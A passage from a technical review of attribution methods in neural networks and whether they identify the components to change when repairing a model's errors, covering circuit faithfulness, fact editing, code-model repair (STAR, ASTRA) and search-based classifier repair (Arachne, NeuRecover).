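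The second-order term described earlier accounts for this response, because the extra backward pass that computes it (as a Hessian-vector product) runs through all the later layers. But a large patch can move the activation far from the point where the curvature was correct. Zhang and Wang therefore also tried a version that divides the patch into five equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

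| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Elsewhere the correction helped, sometimes enough to change which components a researcher would pick. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

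The gains were smallest on factual recall, where the errors were largest. Integrated gradients did little better, reducing the error on facts in Pythia-410M from 68.7% to 63.9%. With enough points, integrated gradients should be exact when only one component is moved at a time, as Zhang and Wang did. But on the name task in the same model, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.8% with about 40, so some of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature. Until someone finds that source, anyone who wants to correct a factual mistake should check the highest-scoring components with activation patching.

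Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate attribution patching's error from a sample of components. They noticed that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B they studied, they ran activation patching on 256 of up to 14,336 neurons. They chose some of the 256 from across the whole range of scores and used the median error in this sample to correct the score of every neuron they had not measured. If the sampled scores were typically 0.02 too low, they added 0.02 to all the unmeasured scores. The rest of the 256 were the neurons with the largest scores. The mean error was 17% to 26% lower than if they had used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest scores.

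This makes little difference when choosing which neurons to correct. Each approach found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, and adding the same amount to every unmeasured score doesn't change their order.

A second version of the method relies on errors that recur from prompt to prompt. The researchers measured the errors in attention heads' scores on some prompts and used them to correct the heads' average scores on other prompts of the same task. On a fact-completion task, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the name task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models. A repair set of assorted wrong answers may not have any recurring errors for the method to use.

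### Small sets of neurons that control an answer

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task. Researchers typically test one by replacing every activation outside it with that activation's average over many inputs. The share of the original logit difference that remains is the circuit's faithfulness, which should be close to 1. Researchers can also replace only the activations inside the circuit, which should remove most of the logit difference.

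In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested the selection on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and took ten backward passes where RelP took one.

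Part of this success came from measuring the neurons' activations directly. A feed-forward layer multiplies these activations by a final matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Circuits built from that result had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from the activations.

RelP also beat integrated gradients when the researchers used zeros in place of a reference input. This matters for errors like the one on the pens question, which have no obvious reference input.

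The same team traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then chose 23 whose descriptions seemed to match a step in the reasoning. When they suppressed the two they had labelled "Texas", the model named capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

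This is strong evidence for the first premise on this kind of question, because the researchers changed the original model and observed its output. But they found neurons that right answers depend on, and interfering with those neurons produced errors. Removing an error requires finding neurons that push the model towards the wrong answer and contribute little to right ones.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. One reason is that the replaced activations change the inputs to components inside the circuit, which then behave differently than in the intact model. Geng and colleagues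 restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of this kind, and the ranking reversed in 96. They did not test RelP, but Arora and colleagues used the same replacement step to test their circuits.

### The same components on other examples and tasks

A correction can carry over to new examples only if they use the components it changes. Li and Subramani examined this in five models on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the name task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

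| | Heads and feed-forward blocks: integrated gradients | Heads and feed-forward blocks: RelP | Single neurons: integrated gradients | Single neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, beyond the loss from removing another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

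The same heads and feed-forward blocks recur across both examples and tasks. Removing the circuit for science questions harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition did. A correction to a whole block would therefore reach most new examples of the task, but at the risk of a high break rate elsewhere. Removing single neurons mostly affected the intended task, but nearly all the neurons on one example's list were missing from the shared circuit, so a correction to them would reach few new examples.

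Each list holds a tenth of a model's neurons, or at least 22,900, so the 4.5% that recurred still amounts to about 1,000 neurons. On most tasks, removing them lowered held-out accuracy much more than removing an equal number of random neurons. The name task was an exception, as removing its shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. A neuron-level correction therefore has useful neurons to target, provided that it selects those that recur across many errors and not the top scorers from one.

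For heads and feed-forward blocks, changing the attribution method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, while those that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

All these circuits explain how a model arrives at right answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such circuits also produce the model's mistakes. On the name task, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 test sentences wrong. The researchers tested one circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier work had found by hand and three kinds of circuit found by automated methods. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations and recorded whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model.

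The circuits gave the same answer as the model 97.3% to 99.5% of the time when the model was right, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time when it was wrong. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it reproduced just 15.2% of the model's errors.

The task offers only two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The circuit found by hand therefore fixed about 85% of the errors and broke about 0.5% of the right answers. By the formula for net gain, cutting GPT-2 down to these heads would raise its accuracy on the task from 99.1% to about 99.4%, though it would probably ruin the model for most other text. The causes of these errors evidently lay mostly outside the circuit that explains the right answers, so a researcher who searched only that circuit for faulty components would miss most of them.

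Circuits may reproduce wrong answers less well than right ones because errors are rare in the examples used to find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions, where a Gemma model had answered 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still kept 80.3% of its right choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the name task, giving errors half of the total weight raised the share of errors that one method's circuits reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

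Another explanation is that models err on close calls, where any small disturbance can change the answer. This accounts for part of the gap. On science questions in a Llama model, a circuit preserved 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. On the name task, however, the gap remained after the researchers matched examples for closeness. The gap was also sometimes reversed, as in a circuit for completing Python documentation that reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers.

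To find the missing causes in GPT-2, the researchers then added heads, each at particular positions in the sentence, to the circuit found by hand. They tested the result on 26,000 new sentences with 225 errors. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, and a simple bias towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, so the added heads did more than make the circuit generally worse.

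Some of the errors depended on a word that should not have mattered. The researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", with the activations for "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had recovered. In many of these cases, the object had affected heads in the original circuit that normally keep the model from repeating the first name, so those heads were responding to a misleading input. This is encouraging for the second premise because it shows that specific components can cause specific errors, but it also shows that an error can pass through components that the model needs for right answers.

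The experiments do not rule out that contrastive attribution would work better. The automated methods searched for components that preserve the model's overall behaviour, whereas a researcher repairing a network can use contrastive attribution to look for what favoured the wrong token.

### Attribution on real failures

Tan and colleagues asked that question with a variant of LRP. Their four benchmarks yielded about 200 failures with a usable pair of tokens. Two authors inspected the scores for each failure and judged whether they revealed a cause. On instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, the scores for the input tokens were enough to reveal a cause in most cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, as with the ban on commas.

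The researchers' perturbation test is better evidence than a map of scores, because people who already know the right answer can easily see a cause in such a map. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token, so the scores did identify words that influenced the mistake. But the model may then predict another wrong token, and the test covered only words in the prompt, not the model's components.

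Tan and colleagues traced relevance inside the network only between whole token vectors in successive layers. This helped explain some failures that the input scores did not, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and, after correctly writing 1.4, gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. They suggest that explaining such a mistake may require following individual neurons through the calculation.

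### Which tokens to score, and how many neurons

Mishra's fragility study found two further difficulties in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The study is about pruning (removing components to make a model smaller), but it relies on the same kind of scores. Mishra replaced each attention head's output with its average and measured how much less probable a chosen set of tokens became. The tokens of the final answer are a poor choice for this test, because a model that has just written "so 12 pens cost $8" will almost certainly answer 8, whatever happens to most of its heads.

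In all four models, which had about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the final answer was so predictable from the reasoning that the measure was saturated. The average loss on the answer tokens (the negative logarithm of their probability) was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, equivalent to a probability of at least 99.6%. In one model, a single head out of 336 received 97% of the total importance. Mishra removed the 40 or 44 heads that seemed least important in the two smaller models. Accuracy on school arithmetic was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when those heads were chosen by scoring the answer than when they were chosen by scoring the reasoning. Results for the two larger models varied too much between runs to show which method was better.

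For corrections, this suggests scoring the first wrong step in the reasoning, as Tan and colleagues do, rather than the wrong final answer. The components that copy the 6 from the reasoning into the answer may score highly even though they copied it correctly. Mishra used only examples that the models had answered correctly, so the size of this effect on wrong answers is unknown.

The second difficulty is that the effects of single neurons are hard to measure reliably. Mishra removed neurons, alone or in groups, from a model with 250,880 of them, measured the change in loss on the reasoning text, and compared the rankings from two halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons (little better than chance), 0.37 for groups of 30, and 0.78 for groups of 100. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by less than the rounding error of the computation.

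The effects of removing single neurons also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons that Mishra examined, the individual effects summed to a small reduction in loss, but removing the whole group at once increased the loss in 45 of them. A researcher who ranks neurons singly and then switches off the top 100 could therefore increase the loss when the scores predicted a reduction. It is safer to test the set as a whole, or to search for a set directly, as Liu and colleagues did with their on-off switches for rows of weights.

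Arora and colleagues' neuron for state capitals shows that 100 is not always the minimum. They studied one kind of question and measured the effect on particular answers, whereas Mishra averaged over all the tokens in many chains of reasoning. A neuron that matters for only a few tokens barely changes that average. An error at a single token is more like the state-capitals case, so there is some hope of locating it in a few neurons. It is much less certain that those neurons would also be responsible for the next error.

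Mishra also tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. Removing the top 1% by this adjusted score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by the unadjusted score. Removing random groups, even larger ones, raised it by at most 0.085. High-scoring neurons are therefore influential as a group, but those that matter most for reasoning are largely the ones that matter for other text too. Researchers could look for the cause of an error in a similar way, by subtracting a neuron's importance on right answers from its importance on wrong ones, but they could run into the same problem.

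## Whether the parts behind an error are the parts to change

Even an attribution that identified the exact cause of an error could point to the wrong neurons to correct. Suppose a model answers the pens question with 6 because the logit of "8" is 2 lower than that of "6". Neuron A has an activation of 4, but the vector it adds to the residual stream affects both logits equally, so it contributes nothing to the difference. Neuron B has an activation of only 0.5, but each unit of its activation lowers "8" by 6 relative to "6", so it contributes −3. Neuron B caused the error in the sense that the model would have answered 8 without it.

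B is the better choice for researchers who can only switch neurons off. If they can rewrite the vectors that neurons add, A is probably better. To raise "8" by 3 relative to "6", they would have to change B's vector by 6 per unit of activation but A's by only 0.75, because A is eight times as active. A smaller change to the weights often does less harm, although the harm also depends on how active each neuron is on other inputs. Researchers could also leave both neurons alone and override the error in a later layer, since the residual stream adds up the contributions of all layers. The third premise therefore requires both that attribution is accurate and that the cause of an error is a good guide to where to correct it.

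### Editing facts at different layers

The first major challenge to this premise came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They first added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of a sentence, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. In a sentence about the Space Needle, for example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured the share of the lost probability that came back, which is called the tracing effect.

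Next they edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn, replacing the true answer with a false one. Their main editing method, ROME, treats the last matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that links subjects to facts, and changes it so that the subject retrieves the new answer. If the third premise held, ROME should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

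These percentages exaggerate the case somewhat, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of how well the edits carried over to paraphrases, where there was more to explain. The choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Tracing did no better on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

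Replacing a true answer with a false one is also the reverse of correcting an error. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks: restoring the output that the noise had produced, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and a task they call Fact Forcing. They ran each task with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads its change over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in any combination.

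That maximum came from Fact Forcing, a task in which the edited model has to give the right answer even though the input contains the same noise as in causal tracing. The researchers designed the task to match tracing as closely as possible and see little practical use for it. Yet it resembles error correction more than the other tasks do, because the noise normally makes the unedited model fail. Editing and tracing use the same input and desired answer here, so this is the task where tracing was most likely to help. Tracing added 2.7 and 3.2 points for the two kinds of fine-tuning, but only 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. Choosing one good layer for all facts still worked better than following the tracing results.

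The researchers' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. Causal tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact without showing where best to change it. Their evidence covers only short factual sentences, two older models and whole feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show whether attribution could help choose neurons within a layer.

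Later work on layers supports the same conclusion. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. This makes the traced layer a poor basis for a correction that has to hold when the wording changes. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every layer in turn and found that one fixed layer usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. In one of the less favourable cases, biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, edits at the fixed layer scored 83%, compared with 89% at the best layer for each fact and 69% at the layer that causal tracing selected.

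But Datta and colleagues also propose an attribution score that combines the gradients for the old answer and the new one, and it chose better layers than causal tracing did. Attribution can evidently help when it takes the intended change into account, although here it found a layer that suits most edits, not the source of a particular error. Causal tracing can also be roughly right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. They found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, and they chose their layers by testing edits directly.

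### When random locations work as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions more truthfully. Following earlier work, they picked the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted each head's output by a fixed vector pointing from its average for false answers towards its average for true ones. This worked much better in the selected heads than in random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect.

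The difference largely disappeared when the researchers improved the edit by training it on pairs of true and false answers instead of using a fixed vector, while still changing only 16 heads. Random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training the change across all heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched the full edit on their own, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

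So a successful correction at a located component is weak evidence that the component caused the error, and the results of a random control can depend on how good the correction is. This may explain why random rows of weights did so badly in Liu and colleagues' control. They tested the random rows only by switching them off, which helps only if those rows contribute to the error, whereas a trained edit can add whatever the right answer needs.

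Overriding leaves the original cause in place, which may be a drawback. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this on a related problem, the removal of private information. They taught two models personal details about invented people but let each group's details alter only a chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the information was without relying on attribution. They then measured how far three existing removal methods concentrated their changes on the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. In the smaller model, no method scored above 0.515 for email addresses, yet one suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method restricted to the correct weights.

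When the models were trained further on other people's details, fewer of the removed addresses came back with the restricted method than with any other method. For phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method held up equally well. Still, the result suggests that the location of a change can affect how long it lasts, even when the location hardly affects the model's immediate answers. It is unknown whether this applies to corrected errors. The restricted method was also given the correct weights, which attribution would first have to find.

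### Repairing models that write code

Research on code-writing models has tested the premise on single neurons. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes STAR, a method that looks for "buggy neurons". STAR chooses layers by switching each one off and measuring the change in loss, then ranks the neurons by activation times gradient (Input×Gradient). It changes the selected neurons to move the model's internal state towards the right token.

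In the main test, STAR raised the share of matching tokens in short Python snippets from 76.6% to 94.9% in CodeLlama-7B. Ordinary gradient descent on all the neurons in the same type of matrix reached 90.9%. In OpenCoder-8B, both methods reached 99.7%. But the researchers used the same examples for the repair and the test, so these figures are weak evidence of how well either method works on new inputs.

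A separate test scored how far a repair changed the model's probabilities on related examples (generalisation) and how far it left them unchanged on unrelated ones (specificity). In StarCoder2-7B, STAR scored 0.93 for generalisation and 0.68 for specificity, compared with 0.96 and 0.34 for gradient descent. In OpenCoder-8B, STAR was again more specific (0.89 compared with 0.53) but generalised far less (0.38 compared with 0.90). A variant of STAR that changed far fewer neurons had almost no effect on related examples, scoring below 0.02 for generalisation in all three models. Targeted repairs can therefore protect other behaviour but have little effect beyond the example used to make them.

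The same four researchers later questioned the assumption behind STAR. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTRA, which repairs code models with outdated knowledge of software libraries. For example, a new release of a library may remove the `loop` option from a function, while a model trained on the old release still includes it. For each programming task, ASTRA receives a description of the library change, a reworded version of the task and a correct solution.

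The method first finds the failing tokens. The researchers give the model the correct solution one token at a time and compare each correct token's logit with the highest logit among the other tokens. A token fails if its logit is not at least 5 higher, even if the model would have predicted it correctly. They require this wide margin because the repaired model must later write the solution on its own, from a different prompt. They repeat this with four versions of the prompt, which yields an average of 85 to 293 failing tokens per task, counting each version separately.

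ASTRA then scores every feed-forward neuron $j$ by what the researchers call contrastive semantics:

$$\text{CS}_j = \sum_t \left|\frac{k_{j,t}\,(\mathbf{c}_t\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)}{s_t}\right|.$$

Here $k_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation at failing token $t$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, $\mathbf{c}_t$ is the direction that raises the right token relative to its competitor, and $s_t$ is a scale from the final normalisation. With a scale of 1, neuron B from the pens example would score 3 and neuron A 0. The formula measures only direct effects on the logits, so it requires no gradients. Because it drops the signs, a neuron scores the same whether it favours the right token or the wrong one. ASTRA keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest total scores and the top neurons in each. The researchers call these carrier neurons because they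 carry the patch into the model.

The patch changes each carrier's vector by

$$\delta\mathbf{w}_j = D_j\sum_u \lambda_u\,k_{j,u}\,\mathbf{d}_u,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_u$ is the direction that corrects failing token $u$ with the least disturbance to other logits, $\lambda_u$ is the strength of that correction, and $D_j$ is small for neurons that are very active on unrelated prompts. Each token needs its lead to grow by a known amount $\gamma_t$, its shortfall from the margin. This gives one linear equation per failing token, or $A\lambda = \gamma$ for all of them, in which $A_{tu}$ is the effect on token $t$ of one unit of correction for token $u$.

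The equations have to be solved together because correcting one token can undo part of another's correction. Suppose two tokens each need 2 more logits, and each unit of correction raises its own token by 1 and lowers the other by 0.5. Adding two units for the first token fixes it but leaves the second 3 logits short. Adding three units for the second then lowers the first by 1.5. Solving the equations together gives 4 units for each token, so each gains 4 − 2 = 2 logits. Because the equations leave out how later layers respond, ASTRA measures the failing tokens again after each patch and repeats the calculation with the same carriers, for up to ten rounds.

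### Overlap between high-scoring neurons and natural carriers

Gu and colleagues solved the equations with every neuron in the selected layers free to change, to find out which neurons a patch would ideally use. They call the neurons that contributed most to this patch its natural carriers, and compared them with the neurons that contrastive semantics ranked highest. The rank correlation was 0.37 to 0.53, depending on the model and programming language. They measured the overlap between the two top lists as the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list. It was only 0.15 to 0.20, so about a quarter to a third of each list was also on the other. Unrelated lists would have had an overlap of about 0.02, so the scores were informative, but the overlap did not exceed 0.29 on any of 1,332 repairs.

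This is because the formula for the patch includes how active a neuron is but not its existing vector $\mathbf{w}_j$. Neuron A could therefore be a natural carrier even with a score of zero. The patches were also nearly perpendicular to the vectors they changed, so they mostly added something new to a neuron's output instead of strengthening or weakening what was already there. A neuron therefore did not have to be faulty to be a useful carrier.

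This is good evidence that the parts that cause an error can differ from the parts where it is corrected, but how much they overlap depends on the method. The researchers point out that the natural carriers come from their solver and are not a ground truth. A different type of patch would have different carriers. Contrastive semantics also doesn't strictly identify causes, because it ignores signs and indirect effects.

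Gu and colleagues also argue that low overlap does not rule out selection by attribution, because a patch can succeed in many different sets of neurons. In OpenCoder-8B, a patch to the Python tasks had to satisfy an average of 247 requirements but could adjust more than half a million weights (at least 128 neurons with 4,096 weights each). This supports their argument, as does the success of random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment. But if many sets work, researchers may not need attribution to find one.

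The researchers therefore compared the rankings by the resulting repairs. They kept the patching method and the number of neurons the same and changed only the score used to rank the neurons. Besides contrastive semantics, they tried Input×Gradient and a contrastive gradient, which uses the gradient of the difference between the correct and competing tokens. The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of tasks for which the repaired model's first program passed all its tests.

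| Model and language | Input×Gradient | Contrastive gradient | Contrastive semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

Over all tasks, contrastive semantics beat Input×Gradient by 11.0 points and the contrastive gradient by 8.1. But it was significantly better than both in only three of the six settings, and much of its advantage came from OpenCoder-8B. Without that model, the margins shrink to about 5 and 1.5 points.

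The ranking probably helped because its score measures the direct path to the output, which is also the path the patch uses. The selected neurons needed smaller changes in every setting, and all of them were in the last 42% of the layers, far from the early layers that methods such as ROME usually edit. The ranking's advantage therefore does not necessarily mean that it better explained what had gone wrong.

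The comparison had no random control, so it shows that some rankings are better than others but not how much any of them improves on chance. How the patch was constructed mattered more than which of these rankings was used. Correcting the failing tokens one after another instead of jointly lowered Pass@1 by 34.2 points, and reducing the margin from 5 logits to 1 lowered it by 31.4.

### ASTRA against other repairs

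The main experiment covered 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks in each of the three models. It compared ASTRA with STAR, AlphaEdit (a successor to ROME and MEMIT), and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a black-box baseline.

| Model and language | Unrepaired | AlphaEdit | STAR | LoRA | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
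| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

ASTRA's average Pass@1 was 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for STAR, about 36% for LoRA and 20.1% for the unrepaired models. It took 2.7 seconds per repair, less than half of STAR's time and about twice LoRA's.

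ASTRA's margin over LoRA is hard to interpret. LoRA came close to ASTRA on Python in OxCoder-9B but hardly improved MiniCPM5-1B, which may mean that LoRA's ten training steps at default settings were too few for the small model. The researchers tuned ASTRA's settings on an eighth of the tasks, although leaving those tasks out made little difference to the results. ASTRA also learned from four versions of each prompt, but with only one it still reached 59.3% on a third of the tasks, compared with 46.8% for STAR.

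The researchers repaired the model separately for each task, starting from the original weights each time, so these percentages do not describe a single improved model. Each repair used a correct solution to the task, and the researchers then tested the result on that task's original wording, without the description of the library change. Pass@1 therefore measures whether a correction still works when the task is reworded, not whether the model can use the new function in a different program. The evidence on rewording is strong. When the researchers tried another prompt style, which resembled none of the four versions, ASTRA's average rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the unrepaired models' average fell from 17.4% to 13.6%.

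To measure side effects, the researchers corrected the models' errors on problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then tested the models on 32 other problems. The similarity of the models' predictions to the reference solutions fell by 0.1% in OpenCoder-8B, 2.0% in OxCoder-9B and 4.1% in MiniCPM5-1B. STAR and LoRA did about as well as ASTRA on the two large models and better on the small one, while AlphaEdit did worse on all three. The researchers did not run the programs to see which had stopped working, so none of these figures is a break rate.

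When a model's knowledge of a library is outdated, the most obvious alternative to repairing the model is retrieval, which looks up the description of the change and adds it to the prompt. Gu and colleagues excluded retrieval because it leaves the model unchanged. A permanent repair has the advantage of reaching every program that uses the model, but ASTRA requires the same description, as well as a correct solution, to make the repair. The experiments do not show how often an unrepaired model would have succeeded with the description alone.

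## Changing located weights in classifiers

The effect of one repair on the rest of a network's answers is easier to measure in image classifiers, because they give one label per image. Researchers can repair a classifier once, run it on thousands of new images, and count the predictions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Much of this research comes from software engineers, who took the procedure from automated program repair. They rank the weights by their estimated responsibility for the errors, search for new values for the top-ranked ones, and keep the values that correct the most errors while breaking the fewest right answers.

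### Arachne step by step

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, an early method of this kind that later studies still use as a baseline. Arachne starts from a set of misclassified images and considers only the weights leading into the output layer, since changes to earlier layers tend to affect more predictions.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and here it measures how wrong the network is on the chosen images. Keep the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for every image in the set.
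2. Compute the forward impact of each remaining weight, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives. This is how much the weight adds to the score of its class.
3. Keep the weights on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other weight beats on both measures.
4. Search for new values for these weights.

Suppose four weights have gradients and forward impacts of (5, 1), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (2, 2). The search includes only the first three, because the fourth is smaller than the second on both measures.

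In the pens example, neuron A's weights would have a large gradient but no forward impact on the difference between the two answers, and the reverse would hold for neuron B. Arachne keeps both kinds of weight as candidates.

The search method is particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 particles is a complete set of new values for the selected weights. In every round, a particle keeps some of its previous direction and also moves towards the best position on its own path so far and the best position of the whole swarm. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement. Positions are better if they have a higher fitness:

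$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{L_{\text{wrong}}+1} + \frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{L_{\text{right}}+1}.$$

$N_{\text{patched}}$ is the number of target images that the network now classifies correctly, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ is the number it still classifies correctly out of 200 that it got right before. $L_{\text{wrong}}$ and $L_{\text{right}}$ are the losses on these two sets, which the search uses to detect progress before any predicted label changes.

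Because the formula uses counts, how well it protects right answers depends on how many images the network classifies rightly and wrongly. With one wrong image and 200 right ones, the first fraction cannot exceed 2, while the second can reach 201. With thousands of wrong images, the first would dominate. *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) replaced the counts with proportions. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this change alone cut the break rate from 34.7% to 8.8%, but it also cut the number of corrected errors by more than half.

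### Three meanings of "repair rate"

A repair rate is the share of errors that a repair corrects, but researchers count different errors. Sohn and colleagues count the images they used to build the repair, so their rate measures how well the repair fits those images. Ishimoto and colleagues count new images with the one type of error they targeted. Tokui and colleagues, in their main experiment, count every error on the test set. Only this last rate can be used as $r$ in the formula for net gain.

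In Arachne's first experiment, each repair targeted a single training image. The researchers had stopped training early so that the networks would make more errors. Arachne corrected the image in 20% of attempts on pictures of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on the test sets hardly changed (−0.12 to +0.04 percentage points).

They then corrected five misclassified images at a time, all with the same error, such as cats classified as dogs. The correction carried over to the test images, where the number of cats classified as dogs fell by 21.3%, compared with 27.5% on the training images. But the network had also become more likely to answer "cat", so it misclassified about 51 dogs that it had previously got right. Over all 10,000 test images, the repair corrected an average of 106 errors and introduced 98, for a net gain of eight images. A similar repair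 on the clothing images corrected 67 errors and introduced 89. Sohn and colleagues say that Arachne is unsuitable for raising general accuracy, because it shifts a network's priorities without teaching it anything new.

Arachne faced its hardest test on a fully trained network. It tried to repair 20 errors from one half of the CIFAR-10 test set, one after another in the same network. It corrected 15, but accuracy on the other half fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a drop of 115 correctly classified images out of 5,000.

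Tokui and colleagues blamed such losses on Arachne's use of only wrongly classified images to select weights. Their own method, NeuRecover, compares the network with its state one pass through the training data earlier to find which images it has stopped classifying correctly and which it has started classifying correctly. NeuRecover selects weights that changed a lot between the two states and have large gradients and forward impacts on the first group of images, but leaves out those that also have large gradients and forward impacts on the second.

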